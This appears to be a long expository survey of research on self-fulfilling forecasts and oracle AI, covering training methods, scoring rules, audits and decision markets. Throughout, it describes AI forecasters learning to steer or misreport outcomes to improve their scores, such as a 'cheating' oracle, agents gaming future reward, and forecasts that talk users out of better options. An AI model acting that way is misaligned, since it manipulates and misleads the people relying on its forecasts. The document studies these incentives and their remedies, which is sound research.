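Armstrong ran the unaware oracle 1,000 times from random starting points. When it started below −2, the outcomes were lower than its forecasts, so it lowered its forecasts, which lowered the outcomes again, until it reached −5, the lowest value allowed. When it started higher, it moved to 4, where outcomes are very hard to predict. Its loss was lower while it was learning than after it had settled. The unaware oracle had a large effect on the world, but it was not steering towards accuracy, since it ended up with some of the worst scores available.

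The 11-answer oracle also ran 1,000 times. Its runs split almost equally between −2, which is a fixed point, and −3, which is not, because both have the same loss. Its list did not include the better answer at −2.5 or the cheat at 2.5. The 101-answer oracle, whose list included both, gave the cheating answer on every turn after its trial period.

These two oracles tried out answers on the world, and each kept the one that scored best. Neither contained a model of people or of itself. In Muehlhauser's argument, a predictor comes to steer events through self-knowledge, but trial and error can produce steering without it.

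On each turn, the program had a one-in-ten chance of replacing the counterfactual oracle's answer with 0 before releasing it. The oracle learned only from those turns. The average outcome after a 0 is 1, so it settled on 1. It could gain nothing by trying to manipulate the outcome, because a hidden answer can't influence anyone. Its answer therefore describes what happens when nobody reads it. When the oracle's 1 is released, the average outcome is 2.

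Armstrong drew the curve to produce these contrasts, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often real forecasters would behave in each way. But the example shows that oracles judged by the same measure of accuracy can settle on very different predictions because they learn differently.

### Why the training method matters

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. After each example, the training program calculates which small change to the network would have reduced the error, and makes that change. When the example is a forecast p and an outcome y, the program treats y as fixed and moves p towards it, so the calculation leaves out any influence p had on y. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as fixed in this calculation. Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) analysed the consequences in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

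For squared error, the full effect of a small change in the forecast on the expected loss is

2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the event's actual chance. The second is the gain or loss from changing that chance. If p is above one half and the chance rises with the forecast, this term rewards a still higher forecast, because it makes the event more certain.

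Gradient descent on recorded outcomes uses only the first term, which is zero exactly when f(p) = p, so training can converge only to a fixed point. For the biased coin with f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p, it converges to 0.75. A method that used both terms would converge to about 0.83.

Treutlein and colleagues proved that small steps of this kind converge to a fixed point if they start close enough to it and the slope there is below 1. For the bank, the starting point again determines whether training leads to 0.1 or 0.9, and the system does not favor either one. Treutlein and colleagues consider such a system safer than one that picks fixed points to improve its score, but only if there is a single safe fixed point or if one reached by chance would probably be safe, and the bank example meets neither condition.

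Other training methods restore the second term. Policy-gradient methods, common in reinforcement learning, have the system try varied answers and then make those that scored well more likely. Q-learning estimates a score for each possible answer and favours the highest. Neither method takes into account why an answer scored well. If announcing a certain bank run leads to good scores, a system trained by either method will learn to announce it, much as Armstrong's 101-answer oracle learned to cheat.

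Developers can also bring the influence back by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a change in training would lead a system that had ignored its influence to start exploiting it. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. They call the incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive weren't there.

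In the first test, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying on the next turn and becomes easy to predict. Guessing above 0.5 therefore increases the current error but reduces the later one.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set up the training to count only the current round's score, so an agent that learned as intended would always defect.

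Systems with ordinary training almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to choose actions that lowered their current score but raised later ones, even though the measure of performance hadn't changed. Population-based training compared learners after their earlier choices had affected their scores, so it favoured those that had made their own later tasks easier.

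Some agents failed even when this comparison took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between rounds. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is already receiving the benefit and appears to perform well. Q-learning, which has no second layer, failed for a similar reason. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time, although its training gave no weight to the future. Training a system only on its current score is therefore not a reliable way to stop it from steering events.

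They also simulated a news site that recommends articles. In the simulation, seeing an article increases users' interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see use the site less. Over 20 runs, population-based training predicted clicks more accurately than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the make-up of the audience faster. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate systems caused less change than ordinarily trained ones, so a developer who tested only weak systems could miss the problem.

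As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that made its surroundings easier to predict left the benefit to the next one. Behavior in the first two tests returned nearly to normal, although agents in small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation didn't work well on the simulated news site.

These systems were tiny, and Krueger and colleagues built the opportunity to influence events into each test. But the second layer of training resembles the common practice of training several versions of a system and keeping the best. If developers compare forecasters on events that the forecasts influenced, they may select the forecaster whose influence most improved its score, even if each version learned by ordinary gradient descent.

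### What training on the past leaves undecided

Byrnes used the term "postdiction" for training only on events that are already over. The system's answers can't affect those events, so even Q-learning would not reinforce attempts to influence them. The problem arises after release, when people read the forecasts and the system is in a situation that its training never covered.

Hudson and Treutlein (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that historical training data can't distinguish between systems that treat the effects of their own answers differently. One system might ignore those effects, another might take them into account and report its actual estimate, and a third might choose the answer with the best expected score. All three would give the same forecasts for past events.

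For example, a question might have two self-fulfilling answers, one that gives outcome A an 80% chance and one that gives it 30%. A system that maximises its expected score would choose 80%, because the outcome would then be more certain. A system that simply reports its estimates could give either answer, and something else would determine which.

It is also uncertain whether a system would treat each forecast separately. It might instead have learned to maximise its total accuracy over all the forecasts it will ever make, in which case it would benefit from attracting many easy questions. If it had learned to minimise its total error, it would benefit from not being asked anything. Training on historical data would reward all three systems equally.

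Hudson and Treutlein give one reason to expect honest reporting. An honest system only has to estimate the probabilities, while one that maximises its score must also calculate which announcement would score best. This extra calculation never improves the score on past events, so training does not encourage it. They also think it plausible that systems will learn to treat each forecast separately. They consider a system that ignores the effects of its forecasts altogether to be the safest design, but unlikely to arise by default.

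The argument from simplicity is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on a capable forecaster, and it assumes that the system has learned only to forecast. Developers also train many language models to carry out tasks, where it helps to plan for the effects of an action. A forecaster that starts from such a model may already be able to plan this way, even though forecasting did not seem to require it.

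### The forecasters in use today

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the AI systems that now rival the best human forecasters mostly combine a language model with a program that guides its research. The forecasting company Mantic wrote in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines, that the most successful approach in tournaments had used off-the-shelf models that, to its knowledge, nobody had trained specifically to forecast. If so, any tendency these models have to steer events would have to come from their general training.

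Developers who train forecasting models mostly use questions whose answers are already known. *OpenForecaster* explains that if a model predicted events that were truly in the future, the developer would have to wait weeks for useful feedback. Because a language model's training data ends at a certain date, developers can instead ask it to predict later events that have already happened. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes how to make such questions from daily news, with fixed monthly collections of articles for the model to search.

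*AlphaBet* trained a model on 1,028 Polymarket events, having it forecast each one from several dates before the event was settled. For each date, the model could search only for articles that had appeared by then. The paper's proof about whether training rewards the right probabilities assumes that the model's reports are independent of the outcome, given the evidence. The assumption holds here because the events were over before training began. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Such a method could reward steering if answers affected events, but here they can't.

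*FutureWorld* trains agents in a way that could let their forecasts affect the events they predict. At eight in the evening, the agents forecast events due to resolve the next day. The system stores the forecasts, looks up the outcomes 24 and a half hours later and then trains the agents on the results. Forecasts can't change some outcomes, such as the highest temperature in Dallas, but others, such as the price of pigs in China, could respond if enough traders saw the forecasts in time. This can't happen while the forecasts stay in storage. A commenter in an online discussion of oracles proposed preventing such effects with a rule that nobody may look at a prediction that will serve as training data until the event has resolved.

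FutureWorld's method of comparing answers would also weaken the incentive. An agent answers each question four times, and FutureWorld scores all four answers against the same outcome. If people read one answer and it made the event more certain, the other three would also score better if they were similar, so the published answer would gain little over them. This protection is incomplete, because an answer that brings about the outcome it predicts still outscores very different answers. It would also disappear if a developer scored each answer against a separate outcome.

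AI forecasts already reach the world through trading. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that one company founder described turning $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Trades move prices, and people read prices as forecasts. A trader with a small share of the market has little influence on events, and Oesterheld and colleagues show in a model that prices end up close to fixed points when every trader is small. The risk would be greater if one system, or many copies of it, dominated a market and the developer trained the next version on that market's outcomes.

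No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model trained on live outcomes learns to steer them. FutureWorld reports better accuracy, squared error and calibration, but successful steering could also produce these gains.

Researchers could easily test this directly by training a model on two sets of simulated coins. The chance of heads would be 0.6 + 0.2p in the first set, where p is the model's forecast, and 0.75 in the second, whatever the model predicts. An honest forecaster would learn to report 0.75 for both sets. A model that had learned to steer would report about 0.83 for the first set and 0.75 for the second. The second set is necessary because AlphaBet found that the usual form of GRPO, which divides rewards by how much they vary within a group of answers, can distort forecasts even when they have no effect on events. A report of 0.83 for both sets would therefore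 suggest a fault in the training method rather than steering.

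## Why rewarding accuracy does not secure honest forecasts

Suppose that a forecaster knows how its readers will react and chooses the report with the best expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues call this score-maximising report "performatively optimal". They compare it with an honest report, which equals what the forecaster believes, given that it makes that report. Honest reports are therefore the fixed points of the reaction function. The score-maximising report is usually not honest, even though a proper scoring rule rewards accuracy.

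### A forecast that is both manipulative and wrong

Imagine an oracle that forecasts in the local newspaper whether a town's factory will close within a year. Suppliers and skilled workers read the forecast, and some of them leave if closure looks likely. Let the chance of closure after a forecast of p be

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The only fixed point is 0.5. Putting this function into the earlier formula for the expected squared error gives

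(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

The same expression can be written as 0.25 − 0.6(p − 0.5)², so the loss is highest at 0.5 and falls in both directions:

| Announcement | Chance of closure afterwards | Loss from the forecast's error | Loss from the event's uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
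| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The honest forecast has the worst expected score. An oracle that announces certain closure raises the chance of closure from 50% to 90%. This forecast contradicts the oracle's own estimate that the factory has a 10% chance of surviving, but it scores better than the honest one because the penalty for the error is small and the event has become much easier to predict. Announcing a 0% chance of closure earns the same expected score and probably saves the factory.

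Repeated retraining would lead to the honest forecast of 0.5. If the first version forecasts 1, the next versions forecast 0.9, 0.82, 0.756 and so on. But the expected loss rises from 0.10 to 0.154 to 0.189 and eventually to 0.25. Each version fits its predecessor's data better than the predecessor did, but its own release then makes closure harder to predict. A developer who kept the version with the lowest loss after release would therefore keep the first and least honest one.

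### The forecaster's stake in the event

Every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, gives a forecaster a stake in what happens. Let g(p) be how much more a forecaster scores if the event happens than if it doesn't, after announcing p. With squared error, g(p) = p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1. A forecaster who has announced 0.5 therefore has no stake, while one who has announced 0.8 scores 0.6 more if the event happens.

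Let g be the forecaster's score if the event happens minus its score if it doesn't. Under a strictly proper rule, g must rise with the forecast p, because otherwise a forecaster that came to think the event more likely would have no reason to raise its forecast. So g can equal zero at most at one probability, and at every other probability the forecaster scores better under one outcome than the other. This is harmless for rain, which a forecast can't affect, but a forecaster that can influence the event will adjust its announcement to make the higher-scoring outcome more likely.

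If the best announcement lies strictly between 0 and 1, no small change to it can improve the expected score. For smooth curves, this gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the gap between the forecast and the truth. On the right, f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, and g′(p) measures how heavily the rule penalizes a small misreport. The gap is zero only if readers don't react to small changes in the forecast, or if the forecaster happens to have no stake at that point.

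Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the score-maximising report. The class leaves out cases where the slope has a real chance of being exactly zero, as it is for rain, so the theorem is about events that forecasts influence.

They also proved that no strictly proper rule escapes the problem altogether. For any such rule, and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction function has p* as its only fixed point and yet rewards a different announcement more. The proof takes four steps:

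1. Start with a world in which every forecast comes true, so that f(p) = p. All announcements are honest, and the forecaster picks the one with the highest score.
2. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of p, which means that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. Its highest point can't be in the interior, so some other announcement p′ beats p* by a definite margin.
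3. Change the world slightly, so that f(p) = (1 − a)p + ap* for some small positive a. Now p* is the only fixed point.
4. The expected score of announcing p′ changes only a little when a is small, so p′ still beats p*.

The factory belongs to this family, with p* = 0.5 and a = 0.2.

A dishonest forecast can be less extreme than the honest one. In the election model described earlier, the favourite's supporters stay at home if victory looks certain, and the honest forecast is about 0.78. A pollster who minimises expected squared error would announce about 0.70, after which the favourite has an 83% chance of winning. The pollster understates the favourite's chances to make the victory more certain, so readers who watched only for overconfidence would miss the dishonesty.

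### Predictable worlds and good ones

Even a forecaster restricted to honest reports may have several to choose from. At a fixed point p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is smaller the further p is from one half. If the fixed points were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.95, the forecaster would choose 0.95. The bank's forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 tie only because they are equally far from one half.

Oesterheld and colleagues extended this to every strictly proper rule and any finite number of outcomes. A fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points always scores worse than at least one of them, because of the bowl shape in the proof above. A rule that treats the outcomes unequally may not favour the most certain world, but for yes-or-no events it always favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point.

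Predictable outcomes can be good, like a calm week at a bank. The worry is that ruin is often easier to predict than success. For example, a closed factory stays closed, while a working one may expand, shrink or change what it makes. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if they never lead to a self-fulfilling forecast.

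Armstrong (2019) argues in *Predicting perverse donors* that honest forecasts can also lead to very bad outcomes even when the forecaster has no preference for predictability. A donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and could give up to £2,000,000, but first asks the recipient to predict the gift. The donor then gives £1 less than predicted, or nothing if the prediction is £0. The only accurate prediction is therefore £0. If the donor instead gave £1 more than predicted, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction would be £2,000,000.

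The original cheque has no effect on either answer, and a donor who added or subtracted a penny would produce the same results. Accepting near misses doesn't make the answers depend on the original cheque. If a forecast within £1 counts as accurate, every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 qualifies.

The example depends on the donor changing the donation by £1 for every £1 change in the prediction, so that the reaction function has a slope of exactly 1. Suppose the donor instead took a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the prediction and 20% on the original £1,000,000, and gave £1 less than that. The accurate prediction would then be £999,995. Armstrong accepted that real donors are rarely so sensitive to predictions, and that most self-fulfilling predictions in politics concern contests that were already close.

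He was more concerned about forecasts that give people a new idea. Suppose a company is worth a million dollars and makes a yearly profit of $100,000. If a trusted AI forecasts a profit of zero, the owner may conclude that something is about to go badly wrong and close the company, which makes the forecast true. If the AI forecasts a profit of $10 million, the owner may look for the one project that could earn that much, cancel the others and put all the money into it, and the extra money may make it succeed.

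Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, and neither is close to the profit the company would have made without a forecast. Scoring by squared error would give the oracle another reason to forecast zero, because a closed company's profit hardly varies. In Armstrong's most exotic example, the digits of a forecast profit of £192,116,518,914.20 spell "SUPERINT" in a simple code. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then produces the profit.

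A commenter objected that a simple predictor couldn't find such answers, because nothing like them appears in the data it learned from. Armstrong replied that it might learn gradually, starting with small reactions to ordinary forecasts. His reply is plausible for a system that keeps training on outcomes after people have read its forecasts.

### When the influence is weak

A slope of 0.8 means that raising the forecast by ten points raises the chance of closure by eight, and few forecasts are likely to have so much influence. Oesterheld and colleagues derived a limit on the gap between a score-maximising forecast and the truth, which shrinks as the forecast's influence weakens. If L is the steepest slope of the reaction function, ignoring its sign, the gap is at most L times the largest value of g/g′, again ignoring signs. This limit is 0.5L for squared error and about 0.22L for the logarithmic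 score.

If L is below 1, there is also a limit on how far the forecast can be from the single fixed point. The distance to the fixed point is at most the gap plus L times that same distance, so dividing the gap's limit by 1 − L gives the limit on the distance:

| Steepest slope | Largest gap, squared error | Largest distance from the fixed point, squared error | Largest gap, logarithmic score | Largest distance from the fixed point, logarithmic score |
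|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

These limits are good reason not to fear extreme manipulation by a forecaster with little influence. If a ten-point change in the forecast never moves the event's probability by more than half a point, the forecaster can't gain much by lying, and its best report is within three points of the honest one.

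An error of a few percentage points can still matter a great deal when the event is a rare disaster. With f(p) = 0.045 + 0.1p, the honest forecast is 5%. Under squared error, the best announcement is 0, which makes the chance of disaster 4.5%. The risk has barely changed, but readers get no warning. The logarithmic score does much better because it imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who rules out something that then happens. Its best announcement is about 3.7%, which makes the true chance about 4.9%. It helps less in the factory example, where influence is strong. There the oracle would announce about 0.96 or 0.04, which score equally well, and either forecast would be off by about nine percentage points.

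The limits also depend on the steepest part of the curve, even if readers hardly react elsewhere. If a hospital sends a nurse to every patient above a certain predicted risk, its reaction function has a jump, so no finite L describes it and the limits don't apply. To rely on the limits, an oracle's users would have to know the slope, which researchers have rarely been able to measure.

When L is close to 1, a forecast can be accurate and still very manipulative. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the event's probability is 0.024 if the forecast is 0, rises with the forecast at a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, and stays there. The only honest forecast is 0.8, which has an expected squared error of 0.16. Announcing 0 lowers the event's probability to 2.4%, so the expected squared error is only 0.024. Compared with the outcomes, such forecasts would look almost perfectly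 calibrated, although the forecaster had made a probable event very unlikely. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, under any strictly proper rule, the gap between the report with the best expected score and the only honest report can be arbitrarily close to 1 if the slope is allowed to approach 1.

They also ran simulations to measure the errors in simple cases. With two outcomes and straight-line reaction functions, for slopes up to 0.5, the error reaches the limit at some position of the fixed point. Above 0.5 the largest gap shrinks because forecasts can't go beyond 0 or 1 and the reaction function comes closer to f(p) = p, where every forecast is honest. The factory's gap of 0.1 is well below the 0.4 that the formula allows.

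A simulation with five outcomes used 1,000 random linear reaction functions and produced results for 948; the other runs were stopped after two minutes. The average distance between the best report and the truth was 0.10, about the error from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. In a quarter of the cases, the distance was above 0.138. The general limit on the error was much too high, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average. The error was somewhat better predicted by how far the honest forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal probability than by how strongly the forecast influenced the outcome.

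Errors of this size would matter to anyone who acts on the forecasts, but the simulations don't show how often they would occur in practice. Oesterheld and colleagues chose the reaction functions at random, without data on real readers, and assumed a forecaster that knows each function exactly.

### Scoring rules that shrink the gap

The formula for the gap suggests a remedy for yes-or-no events, which is to choose a rule whose penalty for misreporting, g′, is always large compared with the stake, g. An exponential function has this property. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let the score be

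(1/K + y − p)e^(Kp),

where K is a positive number that the designer chooses. Higher scores are better. The stake is e^(Kp), and its rate of increase is K times as large, so the gap can never exceed L/K. By choosing a large enough K, Oesterheld and colleagues could make it as small as they liked. For the factory, the best announcement is 0.5 + 4/K, provided that K is at least 8:

| K | Announcement | Chance of closure afterwards | Gap |
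|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 80 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.51 | 0.508 | 0.002 |

The drawback is that the penalties become extremely uneven. Suppose K is 80 and a small misreport costs the forecaster one cent when the true chance is one half. The same misreport would cost about $6,000 when the true chance is two thirds, and nearly $800 billion when it is 0.9. Nobody could pay a human expert on that scale. An AI trained with this rule might become very good at judging high probabilities but learn almost nothing about probabilities near one half.

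A better scoring rule wouldn't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every proper scoring rule that guarantees a small gap for yes-or-no events has very uneven penalties. They also proved that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks, even among moderate probabilities, such as those between one quarter and three quarters.

The exponential rule also gives the forecaster a preference between outcomes. Its stake is always positive, so the forecaster does better if the event happens. For the bank, the rule therefore favours the honest forecast of 0.9, at which the bank probably collapses. A designer could reverse this by asking for the probability that the bank will survive. That would work well for a bank run, where everybody agrees on which outcome is better, but poorly for an election, where the designer would be choosing which candidate the oracle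 should help.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given steepness. In their proof, Oesterheld and colleagues treat the possible forecasts as points on a triangular map, where height is the expected score of an honest forecast. A forecaster can misreport by moving sideways along a contour line. If readers' reactions then move the true probabilities uphill, the forecaster gains more than it loses from being inaccurate. Whichever proper rule the designer chooses, some reaction function will reward this kind of misreport. With two outcomes, the forecasts lie on a line, so a forecaster cannot move sideways. When readers' influence is weak, the smallest limit on error that a designer can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to that influence.

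### Fines, audits and repeated outcomes

Instead of changing the scoring rule, one could fine forecasters for lying. Alan Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* models an expert who reports a probability and may face an audit. The expected fine grows as the report moves away from the chance the event would have had without any forecast. The factory fits one version of the model, in which that chance is 0.5 and the forecast has a weight of 0.8.

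Chan proved that under a strictly proper scoring rule, it is never optimal to report the chance an event would have without a forecast, unless that chance is 0, 0.5 or 1. This holds however large the penalty for inaccuracy, because the gain from a small lie is proportional to its size, while the expected penalty is roughly proportional to its square. Halving the lie halves the gain but cuts the expected penalty to about a quarter, so the gain from a small enough lie always exceeds the expected penalty.

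Large fines make the lies smaller. Suppose that the factory would have had a 0.7 chance of closing, and that the forecast still has a weight of 0.8. Without a fine, a forecaster scored by squared error would announce 1. With an expected fine of 5(p − 0.7)², it would announce about 0.74, close to the honest forecast of 0.7. For the original factory, any fine larger than 0.6(p − 0.5)² makes the honest forecast of 0.5 the best one, because 0.5 is the only forecast that earns the same score whether or not the factory closes.

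Chan also proposes a simpler solution in which the expert receives a fixed fee and only the fine depends on the forecast. The expert then has no stake in the event and does best by reporting the chance the event would have had without a forecast. That report remains accurate after publication in the factory example, but not in the election example. A pollster would earn the full fee by announcing 90%, knowing that the favourite's chance would then fall to 64%.

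It is hard to find out whether the forecaster lied. An investigator can demand a financial institution's internal documents to see whether it misreported a figure, but Chan says it is unclear how to impose a penalty for lying on an algorithm. The model also assumes that an audit is more likely to catch a bigger lie, which requires some knowledge of the true probability. An AI's auditor would probably need a way to read its beliefs directly. Oesterheld and colleagues mention research on reading beliefs without rewarding honest reports, but note that this research doesn't address forecasts that influence events.

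Boeken and colleagues found a way to remove the forecaster's stake in the outcome without an audit. They proved that ordinary scoring rules can fail even when a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist, and traced the failure to the part of the score that measures the event's own uncertainty. They therefore score only an estimate of the forecast's error. This requires at least two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast, such as the results of two patients with the same published risk.

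For squared error and two outcomes, y₁ and y₂, their estimate reduces to a simple product:

(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

Each factor averages p − f(p). Since the outcomes are independent, the product averages (p − f(p))², which is the forecast's squared error without the event's own uncertainty. If a town had two factories that reacted this way to a single shared forecast, the expected loss would be 0.01 for announcing 1 and 0 for announcing 0.5, so the honest forecast of 0.5 would go from the worst announcement to the best. The estimate is very noisy with only two outcomes, but it is right on average, so the incentive is still correct.

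This method also removes the preference for predictable worlds, because every fixed point has an expected loss of zero. A forecaster scored this way would have no reason to prefer either a calm week at the bank or a collapse. The method suits hospitals, which can give the same risk score to many patients. But a newspaper that forecasts the failure of one bank will see only one outcome, and several depositors at that bank wouldn't count as independent cases. For such events, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests having forecasters compete against each other instead.

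## Forecasts conditional on a decision, and competing forecasters

Suppose an intensive-care unit gives extra care to every patient whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. As in the earlier example of the visiting nurse, no forecast would be right once the unit had acted on it. A forecaster that minimises expected squared error would announce exactly 70%, so these patients would get no extra care.

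Rubi Hudson uses this example in *Joint Scoring Rules* to motivate a different question. The unit could instead ask for both potential outcomes, as Zezulka and Genin recommend, and be told that the risk is 20% with extra care and 90% without it. This breaks the loop because both answers stay correct whatever the unit decides.

The forecasts still influence the decision, since that is why the unit asked for them, and only the forecast for the chosen option can be compared with an outcome. If the forecaster is honest, the patients get extra care and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.16. If it claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the patients get no extra care and its expected loss is 0.09.

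### How a forecaster gains by condemning the better option

Suppose a city can try one of two methods to repair a bridge. Method A works with probability 0.6 and method B with probability 0.05, and the city will pick the method with the higher forecast probability of success.

An honest forecaster reports 0.6 for A and 0.05 for B. The city picks A, and the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B, the city picks B, and the expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The lie cuts the forecaster's expected loss by four fifths and lowers the city's chance of saving the bridge from 60% to 5%. Nobody discovers the lie because nobody tries A, and even over hundreds of bridges the forecaster's record would look excellent, since the repairs that cities attempted would succeed about 5% of the time, as forecast.

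In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem affects all symmetric scoring rules, meaning rules whose scores stay the same if the labels "success" and "failure" are swapped. If the user always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric rule for a single forecaster can guarantee both that the user takes the best action and that the forecast for it is honest.

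With two outcomes, the forecaster has an incentive to mislead because it scores better on predictable events. Under a symmetric, strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster expects a higher score from a nearly certain failure than from a probable success. In Othman and Sandholm's example, which uses the logarithmic score, two actions succeed with probability 0.5 and 0.25. The forecaster averages −0.69 if it is honest and −0.56 if it talks the user out of the better action.

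An asymmetric rule can avoid this. If the city adds a bonus of one point for a successful repair, the forecaster expects 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 from A and 0.05 − 0.0475 = 0.0025 from B, so it has no incentive to lie about A. This works well for bridges, but for most decisions somebody would have to put a number on every possible outcome, and people turn to oracles partly to avoid writing their values down. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that anyone who rewards a predictor for producing desirable outcomes is in effect building an agent.

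### Decision markets and the cost of choosing at random

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations make decisions using conditional prediction markets. A company choosing between two software developers would open one market on whether developer A would finish a project on time if hired, and another on developer B. After hiring one of them, it would cancel all bets on the other.

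Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, show how an expert could exploit this arrangement. Suppose the markets give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance, and the expert believes A's chance is really 70% and B's figure is correct. If the expert corrects only A's figure, the company still hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's figure below 70%, the company hires A and pays for the correction. The expert therefore gains by steering the company toward the action they can profit from, whether or not its outcome is more certain.

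Their remedy is for the decision maker to give every action some chance of being taken, and to divide the forecaster's score by the chance of the action it takes. Suppose the city takes the method with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other method 1% of the time. It multiplies the forecaster's loss by 1/0.99 when it takes the first and by 100 when it takes the second. Each multiplier cancels the probability of its method, so the forecaster's expected loss is the sum of its losses on A and B, whichever one the city favours. That expected loss is 0.2875 if the forecaster is honest and 0.6011 if it reports 0.04 for A.

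Randomness alone would not be enough. Without the multipliers, an honest forecast would have an expected loss of 0.238 and the lie only 0.053, because the city would rarely test the lie.

Chen and colleagues also proved that no market can make honesty strictly the best policy on every action unless every action has some chance of being chosen. The multipliers grow without limit as these chances shrink, so the budget limits how rarely the decision maker can take a bad action. If a forecast could earn an expert $1,000 before scaling and the company can pay at most $50,000, every action needs at least a 2% chance. The decision maker must also sometimes do something it knows to be a mistake. For the bridge, a 1% chance of using B lowers the chance of success by only about half a percentage point. But if an action would cause a disaster, nobody would believe a promise to sometimes take it at random,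 and a forecaster who doesn't believe the promise can safely lie again. Chen and colleagues say that it is "simply not credible" for a manager to hire the slower developer.

Rare actions also provide few examples for training an AI system. If the user takes an action once in a million decisions, developers need about a million decisions to get one example of it.

Two later proposals keep the choice deterministic. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report simultaneously without seeing one another's reports, so from each person's point of view every action has some chance of being chosen. This requires uncertainty about the other reports, which experts with the same information may not have. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast something observable that stands in for the consequences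 of each action. For example, the company could give both developers a short trial task and score the forecasts of how each would do. It would see both results whomever it hired, but a trial task may be a poor guide to a year's work.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson uses at least two forecasters, which removes the need for randomness and for stating which outcomes are good. Each forecaster reports a probability for every outcome of every action. After the user takes an action, each forecaster receives its ordinary score minus the average of the others' ordinary scores, so the final scores always add up to zero.

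With squared error and two forecasters, who report p₁ and p₂ for an action that succeeds with probability q, the first forecaster's expected score is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The event's uncertainty, q(1 − q), cancels because it adds the same amount to both losses, so neither forecaster gains from a failure being easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues removed the same term by observing two independent outcomes. Using a second forecaster requires only one, which matters because a city with one bridge has only one outcome to observe.

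If the two forecasters disagree, the user has to decide whom to believe. In the main version of the method, the user takes the more favourable forecast for each action, a rule that the December 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* calls "optimistic". For the bridge, this gives the following results:

| First forecaster (A, B) | Rival (A, B) | City picks | First forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
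| 0.6, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.05 | A | 0 |
| 0.04, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.05 | A | −0.31 |
| 0.04, 0.05 | 0.04, 0.05 | B | 0, but reporting 0.6 for A would earn 0.31 |
| 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.05 | B | −0.42 |
| 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.7 | B | 0, but reporting 0.05 for B would earn 0.42 |

A forecaster who falsely calls option A hopeless no longer deters the city from choosing it, because the city still has the rival's forecast of 0.6. The false forecast then loses score when A is tried. If both forecasters call A hopeless, either can improve its score by reporting honestly.

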